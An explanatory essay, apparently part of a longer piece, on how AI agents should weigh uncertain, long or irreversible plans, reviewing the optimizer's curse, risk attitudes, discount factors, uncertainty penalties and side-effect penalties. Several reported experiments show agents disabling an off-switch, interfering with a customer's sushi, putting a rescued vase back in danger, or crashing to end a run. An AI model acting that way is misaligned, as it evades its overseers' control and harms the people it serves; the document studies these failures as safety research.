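Choosing among options within a plan can also inflate the estimate of its success. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a 2007 paper on decision trees, explains that picking the best-looking option at each decision point makes the whole tree look better than it is. When every step of a plan must work, these overestimates compound. Suppose an agent can choose among three methods at each step, each method works 95% of the time, and the agent's estimates of their reliability are typically off by two percentage points. The method it picks will look 96.7% reliable on average. A four-step plan then appears to succeed 87% of the time instead of 81%, and a ten-step plan 71% instead of 60%.

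In this example, a fixed discount of about 2% per step is the right correction. But it should apply only to steps where the agent chose the method with the best of several noisy estimates. Steps with only one possible method don't need it, nor do steps whose methods all have long records. The correction brings the hunt back to €900 and the archive plan to €810, so the agent still chooses the hunt.

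The number of steps is generally a poor guide to how noisy an estimate is. Ten routine steps that the agent has done thousands of times can have a well-supported success rate, while an estimate for a single step that relies on a brand-new archive service may have almost no support. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* also doubted that there is an obvious prior to use, and one suggested the cruder rule of trusting an analysis less the more complicated its chain of logic is. That rule seems sensible for an agent that knows it makes errors but knows nothing else about them.

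### When the agent doesn't know the probabilities

Suppose one archive service has a long record of working 80% of the time. A new one's success rate could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, and the agent's best guess is also 80%. The two services have the same expected utility, but many people would choose the first. This dislike of options with unknown probabilities is called ambiguity aversion. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, list it as one of several kinds of risk aversion an agent might have.

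One way to build it into an agent is to judge each plan by the lowest probability of success the agent considers plausible. If the agent knows only that its steps work between 93% and 97% of the time, the archive plan is worth at least €750 and the hunt at least €730, so it picks the archive plan. Long plans are at a disadvantage because the pessimism compounds with every step. But if the steps of the hunt are routine, and the agent knows that they work between 94.9% and 95.1% of the time, the hunt is worth at least €890, and the agent picks it despite its ten steps. The rule therefore penalises a plan when the agent is unsure of its odds, and penalises length only when the agent is unsure how reliable each step is.

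It is less clear whether this caution is wise. Not knowing the step success rate does not by itself make a plan worse on average. If rates of 93% and 97% are equally likely, the hunt succeeds 61% of the time, slightly more often than if the rate were known to be 95%. The hunt's average value is about €920, against €820 for the archive plan. The ambiguity-averse agent who chooses the archive plan gives up €100 on average to do only €20 better in the worst case.

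The agent can often reduce its ignorance instead, for example by first looking for duplicates in one small folder. If this trial revealed the true rate, the agent would choose the archive plan at 93% and the hunt at 97%, which would raise its average result from €920 to about €930. An agent that maximises expected utility would therefore run the trial if it cost less than about €10, even if the agent had no aversion to ambiguity.

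### Whose attitude to risk?

The remaining reason is that the person an agent acts for may care about more than the average outcome, which matters even when the agent's estimates are accurate. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 with another that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, but hardly anyone would regard them as equally good. Most people are risk averse and will accept a lower average for a more certain result. In experiments by Holt and Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk averse and 13% to 29% were risk neutral.

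If the company is risk averse too, the double count at the start of this section may not be a mistake. In a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, a plan that pays V with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is worth r(p) × V, where the function r describes a person's attitude to risk. Setting r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility. A common risk-averse choice is r(p) = p², which gives €656 for the archive plan and €540 for the hunt, the same scores as before. An agent that squares the probability is therefore doing its job if its principal has this attitude, though it would waste money for a principal who is neutral about risk.

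This is the best argument for the extra-weight claim, but it concerns the plan's overall chance of success. With equal payoffs, even a very risk-averse principal should prefer a plan with ten steps that each work 97% of the time to one with four steps that each work 90% of the time.

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two kinds of agent, only one of which needs to adopt its user's attitude to risk. A proxy agent represents its user, for example by writing emails in the user's name, so it should copy the user's attitude. An off-the-shelf tool only has to deliver good results, so its developers can set its attitude or offer a range of them, much as pension providers offer conservative and aggressive funds. The choice depends partly on why people care about risk. If a financial adviser gambles a cautious client's savings and wins, a client who cares only about money has lost nothing, but one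 who minds the gamble itself has been wronged. No single amount of extra caution suits every agent, and a user who enjoys long shots might reasonably want less.

When the user's attitude to risk is unknown, Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude. Her example is a carpool driver who finds the rear seat belts broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to have the belts repaired and arrive late. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* objects that this rule gives more weight to the losses people suffer than to the gains they miss. An overcautious investment adviser can also leave a client poorer.

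Caution makes less sense for choices that are repeated many times. The same paper gives the example of a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse a single flip but accept a hundred. The average gain is $125 per flip (the paper mistakenly gives $250), and the chance of losing money overall after a hundred flips is only about 7%. An agent that does thousands of small jobs for a company is in a similar position, so it should be close to risk-neutral about a €1,000 job. It has more reason for caution if the jobs tend to fail together, for instance when every copy of the agent misreads the same kind of folder, because the losses then don't average out.

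People's attitudes to risk are of little help as a model for AI agents. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, a talk for the Global Priorities Institute, the philosopher Johanna Thoma points out that people tend to have inconsistent attitudes to small and large stakes, and expected utility theory doesn't determine which attitude they should change. An agent can also be cautious about the wrong thing. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* imagines a self-driving car whose passenger is very averse to being late. The car drives 30 miles per hour over the speed limit because that gives it the best chance of arriving on time.

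### What better calibration would fix

An agent is calibrated if the steps it rates at 95% work 95% of the time. Suppose the company's agent is overconfident and those steps work only 93% of the time. It will choose the hunt, although the archive plan is worth about €20 more. A discount of about 2% per step would correct this, but so would teaching the agent to estimate 93%. A defender of expected utility can reply to any penalty meant to make up for bad estimates that the developers should improve the estimates and then let the agent count each chance of failure once.

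This reply is right in principle, but the agent needs more than calibration on average. Its 95% ratings could be correct overall because its routine steps work 99% of the time and its unfamiliar ones 80%. It would then overrate plans made up of unfamiliar steps. The agent has to be calibrated separately for estimates with good and poor support, and Smith and Winkler's adjustment tries to achieve this. If every estimate is the true average given everything the agent knows, including how noisy its information is, then choosing the plan with the highest estimate no longer leads to disappointment on average.

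Calibration also takes a lot of data. After 100 trials of a step that works 95% of the time, the measured rate is still typically off by about two percentage points. If all ten steps of the hunt are off by that much in the same direction, its true chance of success could be 48% or 74%. Until better records exist, an agent can reasonably discount unfamiliar steps, provided the discount shrinks as it gains experience. A fixed penalty per step would still apply in full after the agent had learned that a step almost never fails.

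Even perfect calibration doesn't determine which attitude to risk an agent should take. A company with r(p) = p² would turn down the hunt even if it knew every probability exactly. Its agent should then give extra weight to the chance of success, but only because this company wants it to, and other clients may have different attitudes to risk.

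## Simulated planners with short lookahead or a penalty on uncertain paths

Researchers can test whether an agent gains from discounting uncertain steps by building the discount into a simulated planner and comparing that planner with an ordinary one. The first such planners used short lookahead, because an agent with a poor model of the world usually makes its worst predictions about the distant future and may do better to ignore it. More recent planners penalize uncertain paths directly.

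### Planning less far ahead

These simulations come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses rewards to learn which action to take in each situation. The agent usually multiplies a reward that is t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value if γ is 0.99, while a reward only ten steps away keeps 0.1% if γ is 0.5. A common measure of how far ahead the agent plans is 1/(1 − γ), which gives 100 steps for 0.99 and two steps for 0.5.

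Discounting penalizes plans for each step. With γ = 0.95, the archive plan's expected €810, four steps away, would count as €660, and the duplicate hunt's €900, ten steps away, as €539. The company's agent would switch to the archive plan. But discounting penalizes steps that are certain to work as much as uncertain ones.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that an agent can earn more long-term reward by giving less weight to distant rewards when it plans. They evaluated their agents with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 but let them plan with a lower value. An agent with an exact model of its world should also plan with 0.99, but one that has estimated its model from limited experience often does better with a lower value.

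Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. If γ is 0, the agent counts only the next reward, so once it knows the rewards, only one policy can be best (barring ties), whatever its model of where actions lead. As γ rises, more policies become candidates. In a world with ten situations and two actions, there are eventually at least 256. The agent picks the policy that looks best in its faulty model. As with the optimizer's curse, the more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the winner looks best because of the model's errors. Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss that has two parts. One part shrinks as the planning γ approaches 0.99, while the other grows with γ and shrinks with more data, so the best γ usually lies between 0 and 0.99.

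One experiment tested planning with limited data in 1,000 random worlds, each with ten situations and two actions. In each world, the agent estimated its model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of ten random actions. It then planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99, where lower values give less weight to later rewards. The best discount factor rose with the amount of data but stayed below 0.65 on average. That corresponds to a planning horizon of less than three steps, although the agent's score depended on about a hundred.

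Planning further ahead gains little in these worlds because each action leads to one of five randomly chosen situations, so the agent's first actions hardly matter after a few steps. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) found in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that the benefit of a lower γ depends strongly on the data, including how much there is and how quickly the effects of the starting situation fade.

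Limiting how far ahead the planner looked also helped in RockSample, a larger problem in which a simulated rover searches for valuable rocks. The planner had an accurate simulator but could simulate only a limited number of runs before each move. An intermediate planning depth always worked best, and the best depth increased as Jiang and colleagues raised the number of runs from 5,000 to 100,000. In the small worlds, no fixed γ was best for every amount of data, but an agent that chose γ by testing its plans on held-out data came close to the best result each time. This supports discounting future rewards less as the agent gains experience, rather than keeping the discount fixed.

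Short lookahead gives little support to the safety claim, because it leaves out late harm as well as late rewards. If an agent that plans four steps ahead deletes a file, it won't foresee that an accountant will look for it next quarter. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares three ways of guarding against a poor model. It favours a lower discount factor for balancing goals on different timescales, but planning with partly random policies for avoiding a catastrophe.

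### Keeping simulated runs short

An agent can also use its model to generate practice runs, called rollouts. The model predicts the next situation, then uses that prediction to predict the one after it, so small errors accumulate. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, kept these rollouts short and started each one from a situation the agent had actually been in.

They derive a limit on how far the results of such rollouts can overstate the agent's real performance. Let k be the length of a rollout, ε_m the model's error per step, and ε_π the difference between the agent's current behaviour and the behaviour that produced its data. After some simplification, the limit is proportional to

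γᵏ × ε_π / (1 − γ) + k × ε_m

A longer rollout relies less on old behaviour, which reduces the first term, but more on the model, which increases the second. Adding another simulated step is worthwhile only while the model's error, ε_m, is smaller than γᵏ × ε_π, where γ is the discount factor, k is the current rollout length and ε_π is the change in behaviour. With γ = 0.99, the best length is 69 steps if ε_m is half of ε_π, 11 steps if it is 90% of ε_π, and zero if the two are equal.

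Janner and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that learn to run, hop and balance. With a four-legged robot called Ant, their agent needed 300,000 steps of real experience to match what a leading method without a model achieved in 3 million. They compared rollout lengths on a one-legged robot called Hopper. The best schedule began with one-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps during training, but using one-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps trained the robot less well than shorter ones, even though the model was accurate enough for that length, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful.

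The robot's task was still 1,000 steps long. Short rollouts limited how far ahead the agent predicted before returning to real data, and the agent used a learned estimate of future reward for the rest of the task. The experiment therefore supports checking predictions against real data often, which an agent can do during a long plan as well as a short one, but it doesn't show that the agent should choose shorter plans.

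### When longer lookahead works better

Recent planners show the same trade-off, but the best length varies. *HaM-World* (2026) tests a planner that checks the real situation again after every move, varying only how far ahead it plans. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the planner's usual six. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents whose models predict one step at a time mostly did best with rollouts of one or two steps, while a model that predicts a whole sequence at once was less affected by accumulating errors. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), which uses a better model for robots, longer rollouts gave better results throughout the range tested.

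*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against short rollouts as a general rule. Its agent learns only from recorded data. It trains 100 models and treats disagreement among their predictions as a sign of uncertainty. Each rollout continues until that disagreement exceeds its highest level in the recorded data, which often takes between 64 and 512 steps.

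Stopping rollouts earlier cut the agent's average score from 80.1 to 22.5 on 12 datasets from simulated walking and running robots. In the earlier-stopping version, a rollout ended as soon as disagreement exceeded the level found in 90% of the recorded data. The score fell because the agent has to guess how much reward will follow the end of a rollout, and it tends to guess too high. A shorter rollout gives this guess more weight and uses fewer of the step-by-step predictions, which are fairly reliable. With γ = 0.99, the guess keeps 95% of its weight after five steps but only 13% after 200.

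Ni and colleagues' agent doesn't beat every cautious method. The best competing method scored 83.6 on the same data, and the agent did far worse than the best competing method on a set of maze tasks. Still, its success with long rollouts shows that the reliability of each prediction matters more than the number of predicted steps. An office agent could plan far ahead through routine work and stop to check when it reaches something unfamiliar.

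### A planner that avoids uncertain paths

Vanhée and de Graaf built a planner that considers the whole course of events and pays for its uncertainty. A path is one complete sequence of situations that a plan could lead to. The planner works out the probability of every path and measures their overall unpredictability by the entropy

H = −Σ P(path) × log₂ P(path)

The entropy is 0 if only one path is possible and 1 if there are two equally likely paths. In one of the paper's examples, three paths with probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15% have an entropy of 1.44.

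The planner repeats this calculation at every step for the part of the path still ahead, then adds up the results, so uncertainty adds more to the total the longer it remains unresolved. A coin flip at the first step adds 1, while a coin flip at the tenth step adds 10 because it lies ahead at all ten steps. With this penalty, the company's agent would find out early whether the archive service accepts large folders, if it could do so without adding other uncertainty.

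Let V be a plan's expected value and U its accumulated uncertainty. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice, the planner maximises

(1 − W) × V − W × c × U

where c puts value and uncertainty on the same scale. The weight W sets the strength of the preference. At W = 0 the planner cares only about value, and at W = 1 it cares only about uncertainty. The number of paths soon becomes too large to list, so the planner groups paths with similar probabilities and keeps at most 100 groups.

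Vanhée and de Graaf's test uses a simulated robot that has to cross a grid of 30 by 40 tiles. A move from a gripping tile always goes as planned (entropy 0). A move from a normal tile goes as planned 90% of the time and otherwise lands the robot to one side (entropy 0.57). A move from a slippery tile goes as planned 70% of the time and otherwise slides the robot a tile too far, sometimes diagonally (entropy 1.36). The robot loses one point each turn and 100 points if it hits an obstacle, which ends the run. It gains one point for reaching the goal. The direct route has many slippery tiles, where a slide forward can save a turn, while a detour has mostly gripping tiles.

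| W | Expected value | Accumulated uncertainty | Uncertain tiles on intended route | All tiles on intended route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −55.65 | 432.33 | 56 | 59 |
| 0.1 | −55.70 | 379.65 | 54 | 59 |
| 0.3 | −62.33 | 81.05 | 26 | 63 |
| 0.5 | −63.13 | 32.68 | 21 | 63 |
| 0.8 | −65.38 | 2.84 | 3 | 65 |
| 1 | −104.01 | 2.41 | goal not reached | goal not reached |

A weak preference barely reduced value. At W = 0.1, the robot used gripping tiles where they didn't lengthen its route, which reduced uncertainty by 12% and value by 0.05 points. At W = 0.3, it took the detour, which reduced uncertainty by 81% and value by 12%. The number of paths the robot might follow fell from about 10⁴⁹ at W = 0 to about 10⁹ at W = 0.8, which would make the robot much easier for a person to predict.

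### More steps, fewer of them uncertain

As W rose from 0 to 0.8, the intended route grew from 59 tiles to 65, while the number of uncertain tiles on it fell from 56 to 3. A developer who wants a robot to take a longer route to avoid uncertain steps has to penalise uncertainty itself, because a penalty on every step would favour the direct route.

Most of the uncertainty that the robot avoided was harmless. At W = 0, it had less than a one in 10,000 chance of following the intended route without slipping, so the independent-step model would give the plan almost no chance of success. Yet the robot's average score was slightly better than the roughly −57 it would get if it never slipped. Its policy has an instruction for every tile, so it can continue from wherever it lands, and some slips save a turn. Path entropy counts these helpful slips the same as harmful ones.

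At W = 1, the robot took the quickest route to a failure state, because the uncertainty penalty stops when the run ends. Its score of about −104 corresponds to roughly four turns and a collision. Compared with W = 0.8, it accumulated only 0.43 less uncertainty and scored almost 39 points lower. It could also have avoided further uncertainty by driving back and forth between two gripping tiles, but reaching the obstacle evidently involved slightly less uncertainty in total.

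A penalty on uncertainty therefore rewards ending the task, even by failing. An office agent might give up at the first difficulty, which is usually harmless, or delete the whole drive to remove any uncertainty about the files. Penalties on side effects address the risk of deletion more directly. A developer could also require every plan to have a decent chance of reaching the goal, and use uncertainty only to choose among the plans that meet this requirement.

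The grid experiment cannot test whether an agent should give uncertainty extra weight. The planner knows the exact odds of every move, so extra weight on uncertainty can never raise expected value. The experiment measures how much expected value the planner gives up to be more predictable. It also does not test whether more predictable plans succeed more often, because the published tables give average scores and not how often the robot reached the goal. Vanhée and de Graaf used a single grid and left a comparison with planners that avoid risk to future work.

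The grid also doesn't model a user's unstated wishes. The rewards account for every harm, so the robot cannot do lasting damage that its designers forgot to list.

### Penalties in agents that have to learn the odds

A preference for predictability can also improve results when an agent has to learn how its world works. In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) subtracted a penalty from an agent's reward based on how unpredictable each step was on average. In a highway simulation, cars trained this way slowed down and stopped overtaking. With the strongest penalty, runs lasted an average of 29.6 time steps, compared with 24.4 for the same method without the penalty. Total reward rose from 18.9 to 20.9, though scores varied widely between runs. Reward per time step fell because the cars earned less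 when they drove more slowly.

In a roundabout, the same kind of penalty had the opposite effect on speed. The cars drove through at a constant high speed because the roundabout was the main source of uncertainty, and driving fast got them out of it sooner.

*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) penalised robots for erratic movements. With a small penalty, a simulated humanoid scored 479 on a walking task, compared with 317 without it, and average scores also rose on the other five tasks. Across all six tasks, robots trained with the penalty kept 80% of their performance when their bodies were 50% heavier, compared with 73% for those trained without it. But the penalty applies to erratic actions, not to actions that are likely to fail. The paper predicts that it would hurt performance in tasks such as poker, where a player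 needs to be unpredictable.

The closest test of the extra-weight claim comes from Ni and colleagues, who penalised their agent for uncertainty by reducing each simulated reward in proportion to the disagreement among the 100 models. On the 12 walking and running datasets, the average score was 80.1 without a penalty, 80.4 with a modest one and 57.4 with the strongest. A penalty raised the score on one Hopper dataset from 54 to 106, but on four maze tasks even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43 to 5. The comparison somewhat favours having no penalty, because the researchers had tuned the agent's other settings without one.

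A simpler experiment by Ni and colleagues shows how a strong penalty on ignorance can keep an agent from finding a better option. The agent can play two slot machines for 100 rounds. It has data showing that one pays out half the time, but no data on the other. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays the familiar machine. Without the penalty, it tries the unfamiliar one for a few rounds and then settles on whichever seems better. It loses a little if the unfamiliar machine is worse and gains much more if it is clearly better. Trying the unfamiliar machine makes sense because a bad round loses only one payout. Deleting a folder to find out whether anyone needs it is much riskier, unless the agent can restore it.

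## Agents that keep options open

An agent penalised for uncertain steps may prefer deleting a file to asking its owner, even when the deletion can't be undone. Some researchers have instead tried to build agents that avoid closing off later choices.

In the 1970s, economists worked out why keeping options open is valuable. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when the development couldn't be reversed and nobody knew exactly what the untouched land was worth. Preserving it for now has extra value if people may learn more later. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. The OECD defines this extra value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, but not risk aversion.

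Suppose an irreversible choice gains 100 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 100. Acting now is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

Waiting costs 10 but reveals the truth, so the agent can act only if the choice is a good one:

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 10 = 50

Waiting is the better plan, but it takes one more step than acting at once. A penalty of more than 30 per step would make the agent act at once, and a limit of one step would rule out waiting. Both plans gain the 100 in 60% of cases, so an agent that compared only success rates would have no reason to wait either.

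Waiting is less attractive if the agent learns little from it or can repair a mistake. If the information it waits for is right only 70% of the time, waiting is worth 20, the same as acting now. If the agent could fully undo a bad choice for less than 25, it should act now and undo the choice if necessary.

Expected utility already includes the value of keeping options open, provided the agent knows what it might learn. But most reinforcement learning agents treat their reward as a complete description of what people want. Such an agent wouldn't expect to learn next month that the accountant needed a file, so researchers have tried adding a separate penalty for lost options.

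### Counting the situations an agent can still reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for making situations harder to reach. Let R(x; y) measure how easily the agent can get from situation x to situation y. It is the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the best route takes, so it is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is

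d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

Here x is the current situation, b is a baseline situation, and the sum runs over all |S| possible situations s. The agent maximises its task reward minus β × d, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a drive has three folders that the agent can delete but not restore. Each folder is either there or gone, so there are eight possible situations, and the agent can reach all of them at the start. If we ignore how many steps it takes to reach each situation (γ = 1), deleting one folder leaves four reachable and gives a penalty of 0.5. The penalty is 0.75 for deleting two folders and 0.875 for deleting all three. An older measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, so its penalty is 1 in all three cases. Under that measure, an agent that has to delete one folder has no reason to spare the others.

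Averaging over all situations, though, makes the penalty shrink with every deletion. Each one halves the number of situations left, so the penalty is 0.5 for the first deletion and less than 0.0005 for the eleventh. An agent whose job requires ten deletions would have little reason to avoid an eleventh. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the situations people care about, which could reduce this problem.

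### Choosing a baseline

The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting situation, but then the agent is also penalized for changes it didn't cause. In one simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any situation that includes it, so the agent avoids the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt before the customer can eat it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

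The inaction baseline is the situation that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves the sushi alone. But this baseline creates a different problem, called offsetting. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. To avoid the penalty, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

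A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. After the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it whole, so the agent has no reason to put it back in danger. The agent still has to predict and compare the later results of acting and of doing nothing. If it drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, doing nothing at that step wouldn't save it.

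Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices on small grids, scoring the desired behaviour as 1 and the unwanted behaviour as 0, and averaged the scores over 20 runs. In two tests, relative reachability with the wrong baseline did worse than no penalty. With the starting situation as baseline, it scored 0 in the sushi test, where an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the inaction baseline and γ below 1, it scored 0 in the vase test, compared with 0.98 for no penalty.

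The penalty did help in a third test, where the agent had to push a box out of its way. Without a penalty, the agent took the shortest route, wedged the box in a corner and scored 0. With the relative reachability penalty, it took a slightly longer route and scored close to 1, whichever baseline the penalty used.

Doing nothing isn't always a sensible comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

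### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) look at goals instead of situations. Breaking a factory's equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the agent's designers intended but failed to specify. An agent that stays able to pursue a range of other goals may therefore stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody can write that goal down.

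The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total discounted reward the agent could earn on goal i if it took action a in situation s and then did its best on that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing, the method uses

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

and the agent maximises its task reward minus λ × Penalty / Scale. Suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and 4 and 7 after a certain action. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7 and the scale is 16. With λ = 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used, the action costs 0.29.

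The tests of the method used five small grids and 30 random auxiliary goals. The agent must not wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone. Except where noted in the table, the agents with a penalty had an exact model of the grid and looked nine steps ahead.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
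|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Same, without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Same, starting situation as baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Same, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Same, penalty on losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
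| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and penalized gains. In their experiments, as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough for the agent to avoid side effects. But when the penalty weight λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the run, which left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal, so finishing incurred a penalty of λ and earned a reward of only 1.

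### Rewards for future tasks

Another approach assumes that somebody will give the agent a second task in the same place. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the agent an additional reward for how well it could do that task:

r = β × D × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. Vᵢ(s) is the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i from situation s. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. In the experiments, every situation was equally likely to be the next goal.

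On its own, this reward gives the agent a reason to interfere, because a future task might involve the sushi. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a second copy of the agent that has done nothing since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both it and the idle copy could have completed the task. If the real agent needs n steps and the idle copy needs m, the task is worth the smaller of γⁿ and γᵐ, so the agent gains nothing from being able to do more than the idle copy. When each action has only one possible outcome, the modified reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability, and they prove that it gives the agent no reason to interfere.

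In tests, an agent without the additional reward broke a vase in its path, wedged a box, and wedged every box in two coin-collecting tasks, one with two boxes and one with three. A reward for being able to return to the start saved only the vase, because the other tasks required irreversible actions. Exact future-task rewards prevented all the side effects except in the three-box task, where the computation ran out of memory. A neural network that approximated the rewards handled three boxes, but the agent still caused about one side effect per run. Adding the idle copy reduced the approximate version's interference with the sushi from 0.64 to 0.05 times per run.

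The idle copy is an inaction baseline, which can cause offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues chose it because a stepwise baseline has a different problem. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With a stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, doing nothing would also lead to a broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. The inaction baseline does give it that incentive.

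Closing the door and putting a rescued vase back on the belt both undo something the agent did. We want the agent to close the door but not to put the vase back, because rescuing the vase was the purpose of the task. An agent that uses a fixed baseline can't tell these cases apart unless it also knows what the task was for.

### Larger simulated worlds

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They used SafeLife, a set of games that Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). The games are played on a large grid where cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns rewards for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. A hidden score measures how much the agent changes fragile green patterns compared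 with what would have happened without it.

The grid has billions of possible states, too many for the exact calculation. The researchers trained a neural network to compress what the agent sees into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. They compared the agent with one trained by the same standard method, PPO, but without a penalty. Most results are averages over about 20 training runs.

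| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

Surprisingly, one arbitrary goal works. Turner and colleagues suspect this is because destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. The size of the benefit is less certain. When they repeated the first task on newly generated levels with the same settings, the agent caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, compared with 28% originally.

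Agents with a simpler penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, caused fewer side effects than agents with the attainable utility penalty on the red-cell task and the task with more green cells. They also earned less reward, and usually earned none when new cells appeared at random. The simpler penalty is as heavy for moving a crate as for destroying a pattern, while the attainable utility penalty is small for changes the agent can easily reverse.

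Avoiding side effects sometimes took more steps. On the task with more green cells, runs lasted about 780 steps with the attainable-utility penalty and 472 without it. But when new cells appeared at random, runs were a third shorter with the penalty. When the penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving.

### Language-model agents

Nobody can list every situation an office agent might reach, or calculate how well it could pursue 30 other goals after sending an email. Researchers working on language-model agents have mostly borrowed parts of these methods.

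In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the form of the attainable-utility penalty but replace the Q-values with ratings from other models. Their agent plays text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark with human labels for unethical actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rates the available actions for usefulness, and five overseers, all running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, rate them for harm, honesty and similar concerns. An action's penalty is the total difference between its ratings and those of the action with the fewest violations. The penalty's strength rises after an avoidable violation and falls otherwise, which keeps violations near a chosen target.

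| Setting (one game, 10 runs of 100 steps) | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

A mild penalty cut violations by about 40% without measurably reducing reward, while the strictest target reduced reward by about a quarter. The method also made a coding agent deliver unsafe code less often, though the agent solved fewer problems. But the overseers judged ethics and safety, not what the agent would still be able to do later, so the results support the form of the penalty more than the idea of preserving options. Overman and Bayati also warn that controlling the average rate of violations is a poor defence against very rare catastrophes.

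Other researchers focus on whether an agent can undo an action. *POLAR* (2026) scores each tool call by looking for another call that reverses it. Calls that can be fully reversed score highest, calls whose effects the agent can only partly repair score lower, and irreversible calls score zero. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a registry in which people record in advance how reversible each action is. Checking reversibility is much more practical than calculating future options, but somebody has to judge every tool correctly, and an action that is technically easy to reverse may be hard to reverse once a colleague has relied on it.

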